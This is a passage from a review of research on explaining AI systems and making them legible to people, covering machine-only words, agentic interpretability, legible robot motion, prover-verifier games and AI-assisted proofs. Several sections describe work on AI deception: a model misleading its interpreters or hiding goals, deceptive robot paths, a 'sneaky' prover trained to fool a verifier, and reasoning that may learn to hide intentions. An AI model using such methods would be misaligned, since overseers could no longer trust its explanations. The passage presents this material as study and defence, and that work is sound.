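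In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as an odd synonym for the word that produces single-sentence answers. The researchers took this for a failure but tried it anyway. When they added "Give me a lack answer" to their questions, Gemma's average fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had not been trained on the examples, and cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

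Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on the model. Part of the effect may come from adding any such request, since "accurate", a word chosen to be unrelated to length, closed 27 per cent of the gap for short answers. But asking for a "record" answer did not change the number of sentences, so the choice of word matters. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer does not produce the same clipped tone. "Lack" may therefore be a better description of what the model learned than the researchers' own label.

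Plug-in evaluation shows that a description works on a machine, but that description may not help a person understand the model. "Lack" passes the test, yet people learn almost nothing from it. To find out whether a description helps people, researchers would have to give it to them and test whether they could then predict the model's answers.

The seven concepts were also ideas that people already had. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", which describes an answer that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer. The new word produced such answers on 67 per cent of questions, compared with 28 per cent for a prompt with five examples. Examples worked better for short answers, at 92 per cent against 74 for the new word. When the researchers asked for answers that were short, full of numbers and likely, the new words did better overall, so a model can combine them as it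 combines ordinary words. These results don't explain what makes an answer likely. Hewitt says in the post that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned.

### A model as a teacher

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should explain themselves as a teacher would, adapting to each person instead of giving everyone the same definition. A method counts as agentic interpretability if the model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it, does so over several turns of conversation, and keeps track of what that person knows. The person should gain a better mental model of the machine. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and study its parts without its help.

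The model's picture of the learner matters because of what the psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. Lessons below this zone teach the learner nothing new, and those above it are too hard to follow. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because AlphaZero's ideas might fall within the grandmasters' zone.

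In the paper's main hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk teaches a player an idea labelled "super_chess_37", giving help that the grandmasters did not have. The model asks questions and finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It then sets puzzles aimed at that weakness, explains the idea a little at a time, and answers questions. It also quizzes the player and adjusts its next explanation to address what the player has misunderstood.

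The teacher's picture of the learner can be just the conversation so far, in which a player might have said they don't know a certain opening, or it can be an explicit record of what the learner knows and finds confusing. Bayesian teaching also needs a guess about what the learner believes, but a conversation gives the teacher repeated chances to correct that guess.

The proposal remains largely untested. No 2026 trial appears to have had a language model teach people its own concepts and then measured what they learned.

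### Measuring what the learner learned

Kim and colleagues suggest testing the learner on new cases. Let x be an input, y an output and f the machine concept, so that f(x, y) = c is the result of applying the concept to the case. The learner sees x, and sometimes y, and guesses c. The more often the guess, ĉ, matches c, the better the learner has understood the concept.

For example, if a learner discovers in conversation that a model favours flowery answers, she should get better at predicting how it will rate new answers. Hase and Bansal measured this kind of improvement.

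If nobody can look up the machine's verdict, researchers can measure something the concept ought to improve, such as a chess player's rating. If the aim is to change the model, they can check whether people who have talked to it are better at getting it to do what they want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of improving the model might achieve this just as well.

Two-way explanation is hard to test because the learner is part of the method. Her replies determine what the model says next, so two people never get the same lesson, and she can't repeat hers as a beginner. Kim and colleagues, who call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", suggest using language models as stand-in learners during development and real people for the final test. This calls for caution, because the stand-ins in Poché and colleagues' experiments could often do the task without help.

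Randomly assigning learners to three groups would solve much of the problem. One group could talk to a model that keeps track of what they know, another to a model that does not, and the third could read a fixed text on the same concept. The conversations would differ, but the groups' average scores would still be comparable. The model should not write the final test, because if it is wrong about its own behaviour, it would mark learners right for sharing its mistake. The correct answers should come from the model's recorded behaviour.

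Blaha, Abrams and colleagues (2022) argue in *Understanding Is a Process* that a learner can pass a single test without grasping the idea, then fail when the setting changes slightly. They recommend asking a series of different questions, because the pattern of failures shows where the learner's understanding stops.

### Can a model explain itself honestly?

Models often cannot explain their own behaviour. A model may handle long documents badly, for example, without being able to warn anyone. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers, who speak fluently but can't state the grammar rules they follow. They suggest that the person and the model can work out the reasons together. The person describes a case and asks the model what it would do, and both compare the prediction with the model's actual behaviour.

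This is a good reply as long as someone tests the case, because talk alone could leave both sides with the same wrong account. Mayne and colleagues' experiment suggests that much of a model's explanation of itself may be general knowledge that another model could have supplied.

Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. Kim and colleagues concede that agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that is trying to mislead, and they recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses such as checking a model for hidden goals. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, which they thought gave people time to catch up.

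They also suggest "open-model surgery," in which researchers question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of it, much as surgeons talk to an awake patient during a brain operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see. Even a long ordinary conversation gives it many chances to contradict itself. But the accurate record of a person's knowledge that helps a model teach could also help it deceive, because the model can use it to judge which contradictions that person will miss.

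A conversation can also leave things out, because it follows the learner's questions and may never reach the one behaviour that matters. Kim and colleagues accept less completeness in exchange for interaction, and argue that the two approaches serve different purposes. They respond to the complaint that a conversation leaves nothing for others to examine by saying that the model can write a report at the end, which the learner can check and correct. Other people could then criticise the report, though it would repeat any mistakes the model had made about itself.

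### When each side models the other

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. When a person and a machine both work this out about each other, researchers call it mutual theory of mind. Experiments on teamwork have had mixed results on whether it helps, although agentic interpretability is based on the assumption that it does.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 68 people make burgers with an AI partner in a version of the video game *Overcooked*. GPT-4o mini controlled the partner. Everyone played three games with an agent that inferred what they were trying to do and adjusted its plans, and three with an agent that did not. Participants knew only that there were two agents. They also belonged to one of four groups, which differed in who could send messages. The average best scores were:

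| Who could send messages | Agent without theory of mind | Agent with theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Theory of mind made no significant difference to the scores. With only 16 to 18 people in each group, the study could have missed a small benefit. But people felt that the agent with theory of mind understood them better, by about a third of a standard deviation. As with Chromik and colleagues' lenders, how people felt did not match how well they did.

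Theory of mind did help the agent when its partner was a simple program that followed fixed rules. The agent averaged 136 points with it and 115.5 without it. People may have adapted to whichever agent they were playing with, which would make the agent's inferences less useful.

Teams did worst when both sides could send messages. Most people who could write to the agent sent fewer than one message per game, and participants said messages took attention away from cooking. Participants worked out what the agent intended by watching it.

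*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (2025) concludes from this study that good teamwork does not require an AI with theory of mind, only a system in which both sides can adapt. It adds that pretending an AI has theory of mind might do harm. The first point is reasonable, but the experiment does not support the second. Zhang and colleagues varied messages and theory of mind separately, and lower scores were associated with the messages, not with theory of mind.

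Other agents have done better. In *DPMT* (2025), 30 people played a cooperative game on three maps and scored higher with an agent built around theory of mind than with the comparison agents. But agents can differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about theory of mind than testing the same agent with and without it.

The experiments show that a student's sense of being understood is poor evidence that a model's picture of the student is helping. They don't show that the picture is useless, because neither game is much like a lesson. A cook who stops to read a message loses time, while a chess student can stop and think for as long as she likes.

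### Ratify, refute, revise or reject

Researchers can also judge understanding from the record of an exchange instead of asking people how it felt. Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023), in *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, set out a protocol for this, called PXP. A person and a machine discuss a case, such as an X-ray. Each message contains a prediction, an explanation and a tag, which depends on how the sender's own view compares with the last message received:

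| Sender's view of the other's message | Tag |
|---|---|
| Agrees with both the prediction and the explanation | Ratify |
| Agrees with only one of them, and changes their own view | Revise |
| Agrees with only one of them, and does not change their view | Refute |
| Disagrees with both | Reject |

An exchange is intelligible for the person if the person's tags include at least one "ratify" or "revise" and no "reject". It is intelligible for the machine if the machine's tags meet the same condition, and two-way intelligible if it is intelligible for both.

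Suppose a machine names the right disease by luck but gives a nonsensical reason. The radiologist refutes the reason and supplies a better one. The machine revises its view but produces more nonsense, which she also refutes. By the definition, the exchange is intelligible for the machine but not for her. If the machine's reason had led her to revise her own diagnosis, and the machine had then ratified the revision, the exchange would have been two-way intelligible, with the machine as the teacher.

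Baskar and colleagues applied the tags to an earlier study in which a radiologist assessed a program's explanations for 30 X-rays of possible Covid patients. In their reading, the radiologist ratified 17 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2, so 17 were intelligible under the paper's formal definition. In one refutation, the radiologist complained that the explanation ignored a cloudy patch in the upper right lung, so the radiologist had obviously understood it. Under the paper's informal principles, refuting an explanation shows that it was intelligible, which would bring the total to 28. The formal definition is stricter because a tag alone can't show whether someone understood the explanation and disagreed or didn't understand it.

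Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, ran PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It diagnosed X-rays and planned how to make drug molecules, in exchanges of up to ten messages. For the X-rays, a database of experts' reports stood in for the person. For the molecules, a chemist among the authors took part, and two chemists with different levels of training did further runs. Each set had 20 exchanges:

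| Number of exchanges out of 20 | X-rays (database) | Molecules (author) | Molecules (first chemist) | Molecules (second chemist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side only ratified or revised | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| The same, with at least one revision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machine side only ratified or revised, with at least one revision | 15 | 10 | 8 | 11 |

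The numbers in the first row are high partly because of the rules. Neither side could reject a message until the exchange had reached a set length, and any earlier rejection counted as a refutation or revision.

The third row is Mestha and colleagues' version of Michie's ultra-strong standard, in which the machine teaches the person. No exchange met it. The X-ray exchanges couldn't, because a database stood in for the person and could not revise its answers. In all the other exchanges counted in the second row, the person immediately agreed with Claude's first message. The machine, as the learner, met the same standard in 40 to 75 per cent of exchanges, so most of the visible learning was by the machine from the human side.

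Even a revision may not mean that anyone has learned something. In the X-ray runs, Claude could revise its answer only if the change made Claude more accurate on a separate set of cases, and its performance improved as the exchanges went on. The runs with the two chemists had no such check, and Claude sometimes accepted a correction without improving.

*Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of protocols for AI agents, describes PXP as a formal way to measure how far two sides understand each other. The tags clearly record who agreed and who gave way. But people also agree with advice they haven't checked, so a "ratify" needs to be backed by a test on new cases. Mestha and colleagues did not compare the chemists' performance before and after the exchanges, because they found it hard to set a baseline for specialists with different expertise. Each chemist could have served as their own baseline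 by planning a few molecules alone before the first exchange and a few different ones after the last.

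## Building machines that are easier to follow

Designers can make a machine easier to follow by changing its behaviour, whereas explanations, new words and conversation are meant to improve what a person knows about it. A robot can move so that bystanders see early what it is reaching for, and a language model can learn to write solutions that a reader can check. These changes usually make the machine somewhat slower or less accurate, and they can also remove unfamiliar methods that people might want to learn.

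### Predictable and legible motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully in a note that someone else has to read.

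Suppose a robot is reaching for the cup on the right of a pair. Observers expect it to move efficiently, so the most predictable path is a straight line. But at first a straight line brings the robot's hand nearer to both cups. If the hand swings out to the right, away from the other cup, the goal becomes clear sooner.

To plan such a path, the robot estimates what an observer would infer at each moment:

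P(G | path so far) = exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now)) ÷ (the sum of the same term over every possible goal)

V_G(x) is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position x, and the observer starts out thinking each goal equally likely. The legibility of a whole path is then a weighted average over time:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

G* is the robot's real goal. The weight f(t) can be T − t, the time left in a movement that lasts T, so early moments get more weight.

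In a made-up case, the cups stand 30 cm apart, the hand starts 52 cm from each, and every 10 cm of movement costs one unit. A quarter of the way along the straight path, the hand is 13 cm nearer the right-hand cup and 10 cm nearer the other. The observer's probability for the right-hand cup is therefore e^1.3 ÷ (e^1.3 + e^1.0), or 57 per cent. The table compares this path with one that swings out to the right first and is 58 cm long:

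| Share of the path completed | Weight | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 3 | 57% | 67% |
| Half | 2 | 68% | 81% |
| Three quarters | 1 | 83% | 88% |
| Weighted average | | 65% | 75% |

Exaggeration doesn't always help. If the robot were reaching for a third cup between these two, a bend to either side would suggest one of the outer cups, so the straight path would be the most legible as well as the most predictable.

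Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a person. Some participants rated how well a path matched the one they had imagined. Others stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and scored more for answering correctly and early. This second group averaged 6.75 on the legible paths and 5.73 on the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The first group rated the predictable paths as better matches by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, each accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation.

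HERB was an exception, because people did not find its straight path more predictable than its bent one. When the researchers asked five people how they expected HERB to move, each imagined something different. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. Designers can't make a robot match people's expectations without knowing what people think it can do.

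A path can also be too exaggerated. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, legibility scores rose as the dot's path bent further from the straight line, then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people gave a judgement halfway through. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither goal. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path may be.

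Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance when people and robots worked together physically, and increased people's trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deception, since a robot that can estimate what an observer infers can also choose a path that misleads the observer.

### Change the plan or correct the person

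The same choice arises with whole plans. Suppose a hospital robot's map shows that a corridor reopened this morning, which cuts a delivery from seven minutes to five. If the robot uses the corridor, a nurse who hasn't heard it's open will think the robot has gone the wrong way. The robot can take the seven-minute route, which makes sense to her, or take the shorter one and tell her that the corridor is open.

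Researchers call the first option explicable planning and the second model reconciliation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model of the task. It is complete if, in the corrected model:

cost of the robot's plan = cost of the best possible plan

Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives anywhere. Its plan for moving a block is to pick the block up, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. A person may think the second step is a waste of time because they don't know three facts:

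1. Fetch can't drive until it has tucked its arm.
2. Fetch can't drive until it has crouched.
3. Tucking the arm also makes Fetch crouch.

The first fact is enough, because a person who knows it can see that the four-step plan is the shortest that works. The method looks for the smallest set of facts with this effect. Fetch can't use the explicable plan here, because driving off with its arm out, as the person expects, could make it topple over.

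The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If they later learn the second fact but not the third, they will think Fetch has forgotten to crouch. Telling them the first and third facts at the start would prevent this. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more of the truth cannot undo it. Monotonic explanations usually have to be longer.

The number of facts in an explanation is not enough to predict which explanation people will prefer. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value some corrections more than others, even when the corrections are equivalent in theory. The same group's empirical paper, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), adds that even when a robot has an accurate model of a person's beliefs, it is hard to account for that person's abilities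 and preferences.

A more basic limit is that the method assumes a person with the right facts can find the best plan as well as the machine can. This is reasonable for Fetch and the block. But when Michael Redmond saw move 37, he already knew the rules of Go, the position on the board and AlphaGo's aim, so model reconciliation would have had no false belief to correct and would have produced an empty explanation. It can supply missing facts, but it can't give a person a concept they lack or the ability to search thousands of continuations.

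### Chess programs that suit people

Chess programmers have tried both imitating people and adapting to them. Maia, a set of neural networks from 2020, learned from online games to predict the move a player of a given rating would make. A program that imitates club players well will play at roughly their level, so Maia lacks most of the strength that makes AlphaZero worth studying. But people at that level might choose the same moves themselves.

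*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) describes chess programs that stay strong but allow for a weaker partner. They were tested in variants in which two partners share one side. In one variant, hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses its move, so a brilliant choice of piece is no use if the partner then moves it to the wrong square. The new programs did better in these team games than a leading program based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

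Their partners were weaker chess engines, so the result doesn't show that people would work well with them. It also doesn't show that the weaker partner understood anything, because a strong player can help a weak one just by avoiding positions where the weak one is likely to blunder.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A written solution is legible if a reader can check its reasoning from what is on the page. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to write such solutions to school mathematics problems. The model, called the prover, had to convince a much smaller model, the verifier. Both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round of training had two stages:

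1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using a mixture of solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and a sneaky one for incorrect solutions that it rated highly.

Ideally, the helpful prover's solutions are all correct, the verifier accepts all of them, and no sneaky prover can make the verifier accept a wrong one.

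One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the answer is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. By the third round, its arithmetic was correct, but it used 5 instead of 3 for Aliya's age, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A hurried reader could easily miss that mistake.

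Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the training also helped people by having 75 contractors judge solutions in 45 seconds each, which produced 15,983 judgements. They also tested a prover trained only to get the right answer. It became the most accurate at solving problems, but it began solving each problem several ways, so its solutions grew longer, and they eventually became largely unintelligible. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking these highly optimised solutions as when checking less optimised ones.

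In the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over successive rounds, and by the end they were as accurate as they were on the untrained prover's solutions. The game therefore prevented the loss of clarity that comes with training for correctness alone, but it did not make the solutions clearer than they were at the start. The prover gained about half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for right answers, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

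In a pilot study, people also got worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. The ten participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result. Still, the method trains one model to write checkable solutions and another to write convincing false ones, and a developer has to keep the second model from reaching users.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote poorly. A verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover made training unstable. All the problems were simple, and the training needed known answers, which harder subjects often lack.

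### Separating the working from the write-up

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their design caused part of the tax, because the prover had to solve the problem in the same text it wrote for the verifier. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn its working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this. Their solver trained only for correctness, and a translator then rewrote its solutions for a small verifier. The results on 1,024 school mathematics problems were:

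| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappeared, but the comparison may overstate how much the translator helped. The ordinary prover had no separate space to work in before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low score. They used small models from 2023 and 2024. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, but did not test whether people found them easier to check.

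Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same answer as the solver. This is a weaker standard than matching what the solver computed, since a translator could reach the same answer by a different argument. The difference doesn't matter to someone who needs to check the answer. But if the solver has found a new method, the translator might replace it with a familiar one, and the reader would never see the new method.

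### Can people read a model's working?

Many language models now write long reasoning before they answer. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (March 2026) is an attempt to score how easy this text is to follow. It combines measures of length, repetition and backtracking with a test of whether a weaker model can take over an unfinished piece of reasoning and complete it successfully.

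Each measure captures something a human reader would care about, but none is enough. The shortest text is a bare answer, which gives a reader nothing to check. Backtracking makes an argument harder to follow, but it shows which ideas the model tried and dropped, and these can be the most useful part for someone learning the subject. The takeover test guards well against short but useless text, as long as the unfinished reasoning doesn't already reveal the answer.

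A weaker model may also benefit from text that wouldn't help a person. The word "lack" made Gemma's answers shorter, but people learned almost nothing from it. In Hong and Roth's experiment with encyclopedia passages, step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-5-mini far more than short justifications did, but GPT-5-mini doesn't get tired when it reads long text. A person with only a minute to read might well learn more from a short justification.

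Text that helps a model reach the right answer isn't necessarily clear to people. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had the most trouble checking solutions from the prover that solved problems best. Solving a problem several ways may help a model settle on the right answer, but it gives a reader several arguments to check, and the contractors had only 45 seconds per solution.

Kirchner and colleagues warn against training the reasoning itself to be readable, because any pressure on this text may make the model less accurate and may also teach it to hide its intentions. A readable summary written afterwards avoids the risk to accuracy and leaves the original reasoning for anyone who needs to investigate. However, most people will read the summary, which may differ from what the model did.

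### When clarity would remove the discovery

A machine that has to be predictable will rarely surprise people, even with a good move or plan. A program such as Maia, built to choose the moves people expect, would almost never play a move like AlphaGo's move 37. An explicable planner would have the same problem, because it avoids plans that look bad in the person's current model, including any that are better than the person realises.

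Legibility leaves more room for novelty, since a legible path can be unexpected. The hand that swings wide of the cup moves strangely to make its goal clear. But this works only if the observer has thought of the real goal. When AlphaZero withdrew its queen from an attack to move its pieces across the board, most players would not have had that plan in mind, and no small change to the moves would have revealed it. They would have concluded that the moves fitted none of the plans they had considered, much as some people decided that the dot was heading for neither goal.

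Prover-verifier training can discourage new methods too. The version that worked best penalized any solution that the verifier rated at or below the average for its problem, even if the solution was correct. This probably did little harm on school problems, which have standard solutions. In research mathematics, a weak verifier might rate a correct proof that used an unfamiliar idea below a wrong proof in a familiar style, and the prover would learn to avoid the idea. Kirchner and colleagues think a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check some work at all.

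Schut and colleagues faced a similar problem, but they tested AlphaZero's concepts for teachability only after it had finished training, and set nearly all of them aside. If they had made the test part of training, AlphaZero might never have developed some of the ideas that grandmasters later learned from it. Because they tested afterwards, the rejected concepts remain in the network for anyone who finds a better way to teach them.

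This order suits problems where people have time to study the result. It doesn't suit a robot arm in a kitchen, where a person has to know which cup the arm is reaching for before their own hand gets in the way. A slower, more obvious movement is better there, even if it is six centimetres longer.

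## Results that can be checked but not followed

People may fail to understand a machine's result even when they have plenty of time to study it. Chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain, are an early example. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, and strong players cannot explain some of the winning moves.

### Perfect play with no visible plan

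An endgame table lists every arrangement of a given set of pieces and the result of each with best play. A program builds it backwards:

1. It marks every position in which White has already won.
2. It marks every position from which White can move to a marked one.
3. It marks every position in which Black has to move and all of Black's moves lead to marked ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark, and records how many moves each win takes.

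The program has to consider 462 × 64³ arrangements, or about 121 million, for two bishops against a knight. The two kings can stand in 462 ways, counting rotations and mirror images as one, and each of the other three pieces can stand on any of 64 squares.

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed this table in 1983. Chess books had long taught that the knight could draw, because in 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a defensive position that seemed to hold. The table shows that the bishops win even there, though they may need up to 66 moves. Later tables contain much longer wins. Lewis Stiller found one of 243 moves in the early 1990s, and Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found one of 517 in 2006. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner does.

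Anyone with the table can check one of these wins by looking up all of Black's replies to each of White's moves and confirming that the number of moves left keeps falling. But the table contains only that number, while a human plan has stages, such as driving the king to the edge and then trapping the knight.

John Roycroft, a British authority on endgames, used Thompson's table to try to learn the endgame of two bishops against a knight. He studied the table's play at length, in work connected with Donald Michie's research in Glasgow, and then tried to win against its perfect defence. He learned to handle parts of the endgame but did not master all of it. This is one expert's experience with one endgame, so it shows only that access to every correct answer may not be enough to learn how to play.

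The American champion Walter Browne had more success with an easier endgame. In the late 1970s he bet that he could beat Thompson's table with a queen against a rook within 50 moves, from a position that perfect play wins in 31. He failed, studied the endgame, and won the rook on the fiftieth move of a second attempt. Browne could win without understanding the table's best moves because the limit left him 19 moves to spare for an imperfect method.

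### Michie's human window

Michie, whose criteria for machine learning include teaching people what the machine has learned, explained these difficulties with what he called the human window. People can follow a method only if it requires neither too much memory nor too much calculation. The ways of playing two bishops against a knight illustrate the limits:

| Method | What the player must remember | What the player must calculate |
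|---|---|---|
| Endgame table | About 121 million entries | Almost nothing |
| Complete search | The rules of chess | Every line, up to 66 moves deep |
| A human method, if one exists | Some patterns and goals | A few moves ahead |

The table and the search both play perfectly but fall outside the window of what people can follow. Cognitive scientists later developed this idea into the "cognitive window", which Ai and colleagues used for the Island Game.

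Making a method smaller doesn't always make it understandable. Around 1980 Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learned decision trees that correctly classified positions from a simple chess endgame. The trees were far smaller than a lookup table, but chess experts could make little sense of them. Alen Shapiro, working with Michie, then had an expert divide a similar problem into named parts, and the program learned a small tree for each part. People could read the result because each question in it meant something to them.

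Michie worried that the mismatch he saw in chess would also affect operators of power stations and air-traffic systems during an emergency, when they would have no time to study what the machine was doing. In 2026 mathematicians also needed time to study what machines had done, though they have more of it than operators in an emergency.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had found such a breakdown. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

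OpenAI published a 166-page paper and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that his colleagues therefore seemed to agree that the proof was correct. But he said the paper "doesn't teach us much". It did not show which parts were important, which were routine, or how the ideas might apply elsewhere. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medal winner, had found it very hard to gain any understanding from it.

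Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called the paper terribly written. He was working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and believed OpenAI had learned of their approach, which OpenAI denied. He admitted that the preliminary results he had rushed out in response with heavy use of AI were not well written either. Gómez-Serrano had also spent years on the problem and had written papers with Buckmaster. Maynard works in number theory, a different field, so his complaint is the most independent of the three.

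On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force acting on the fluid. Understanding AI describes this result as stronger than OpenAI's. The paper attracted little attention because Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day.

### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part 1/2. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database holds more than 103 billion of these other zeros, all with real part 1/2.

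The zeros matter because they control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Each one adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the height of the wave grows roughly as

x^(real part of the zero)

At x = 10¹², a zero with real part 1/2 gives a wave on the scale of a million, while a zero with real part 3/4 would give one on the scale of a billion (both figures leave out a divisor that depends on the zero). If the hypothesis is true, the primes are about as evenly spread as they can be.

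Nearly all mathematicians already believed this, so they learned little from confirmation alone. In an interview that Understanding AI quotes, Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, said that people value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

### A proof in 17.4 million lines

Alpöge worked on the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He released a four-page note and a Lean library of 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he wrote that he had chosen the approach, and that Claude had then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. In a footnote, he conceded that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary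 of them "might make zero sense". According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, he also described himself as not well versed in automorphic forms, the field the proof relies on.

Many early reports said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but no document supports that figure. According to Business Standard, Alpöge said on 23 November that it had been a joke and that he found large numbers extremely funny. He had not wanted to publish a sloppy write-up and did not think he could produce a readable one. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still gave the page count as fact in December.

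Some mathematicians thought he should have waited. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Tao was milder and noted that there was at least a human author to consult.

### What the checks cover

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks a proof against a few logical axioms and rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Unlike Claude, the kernel follows fixed rules, so a persuasive but invalid argument has no effect on it.

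The kernel does not check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem people care about. A person could prove that 2 is prime and name the theorem "RiemannHypothesis", and the proof would still pass. Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which are short enough for a person to inspect even when the proof is not.

On 21 November the communities behind Lean and its main library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had confirmed that it used Mathlib's standard definition of the hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled, that several independent checkers accepted the complete proof, and that two comparison tools matched its five main theorems to the intended statements. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a detailed log. A few extra checks were still running on 22 November,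 but no completed check had found an error.

This is strong evidence that the hypothesis is true. The proof could be wrong only if specialists had missed a mistake in the standard definition, or if several separately written checkers shared a flaw. A reader of an ordinary 200-page proof rarely has such good grounds for confidence. In 1993 a reviewer found a serious gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and Wiles needed another year to repair it.

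The Clay Institute has stricter rules for its prize. It requires publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians, so Alpöge's proof cannot qualify before late 2028.

### Making the proof shorter

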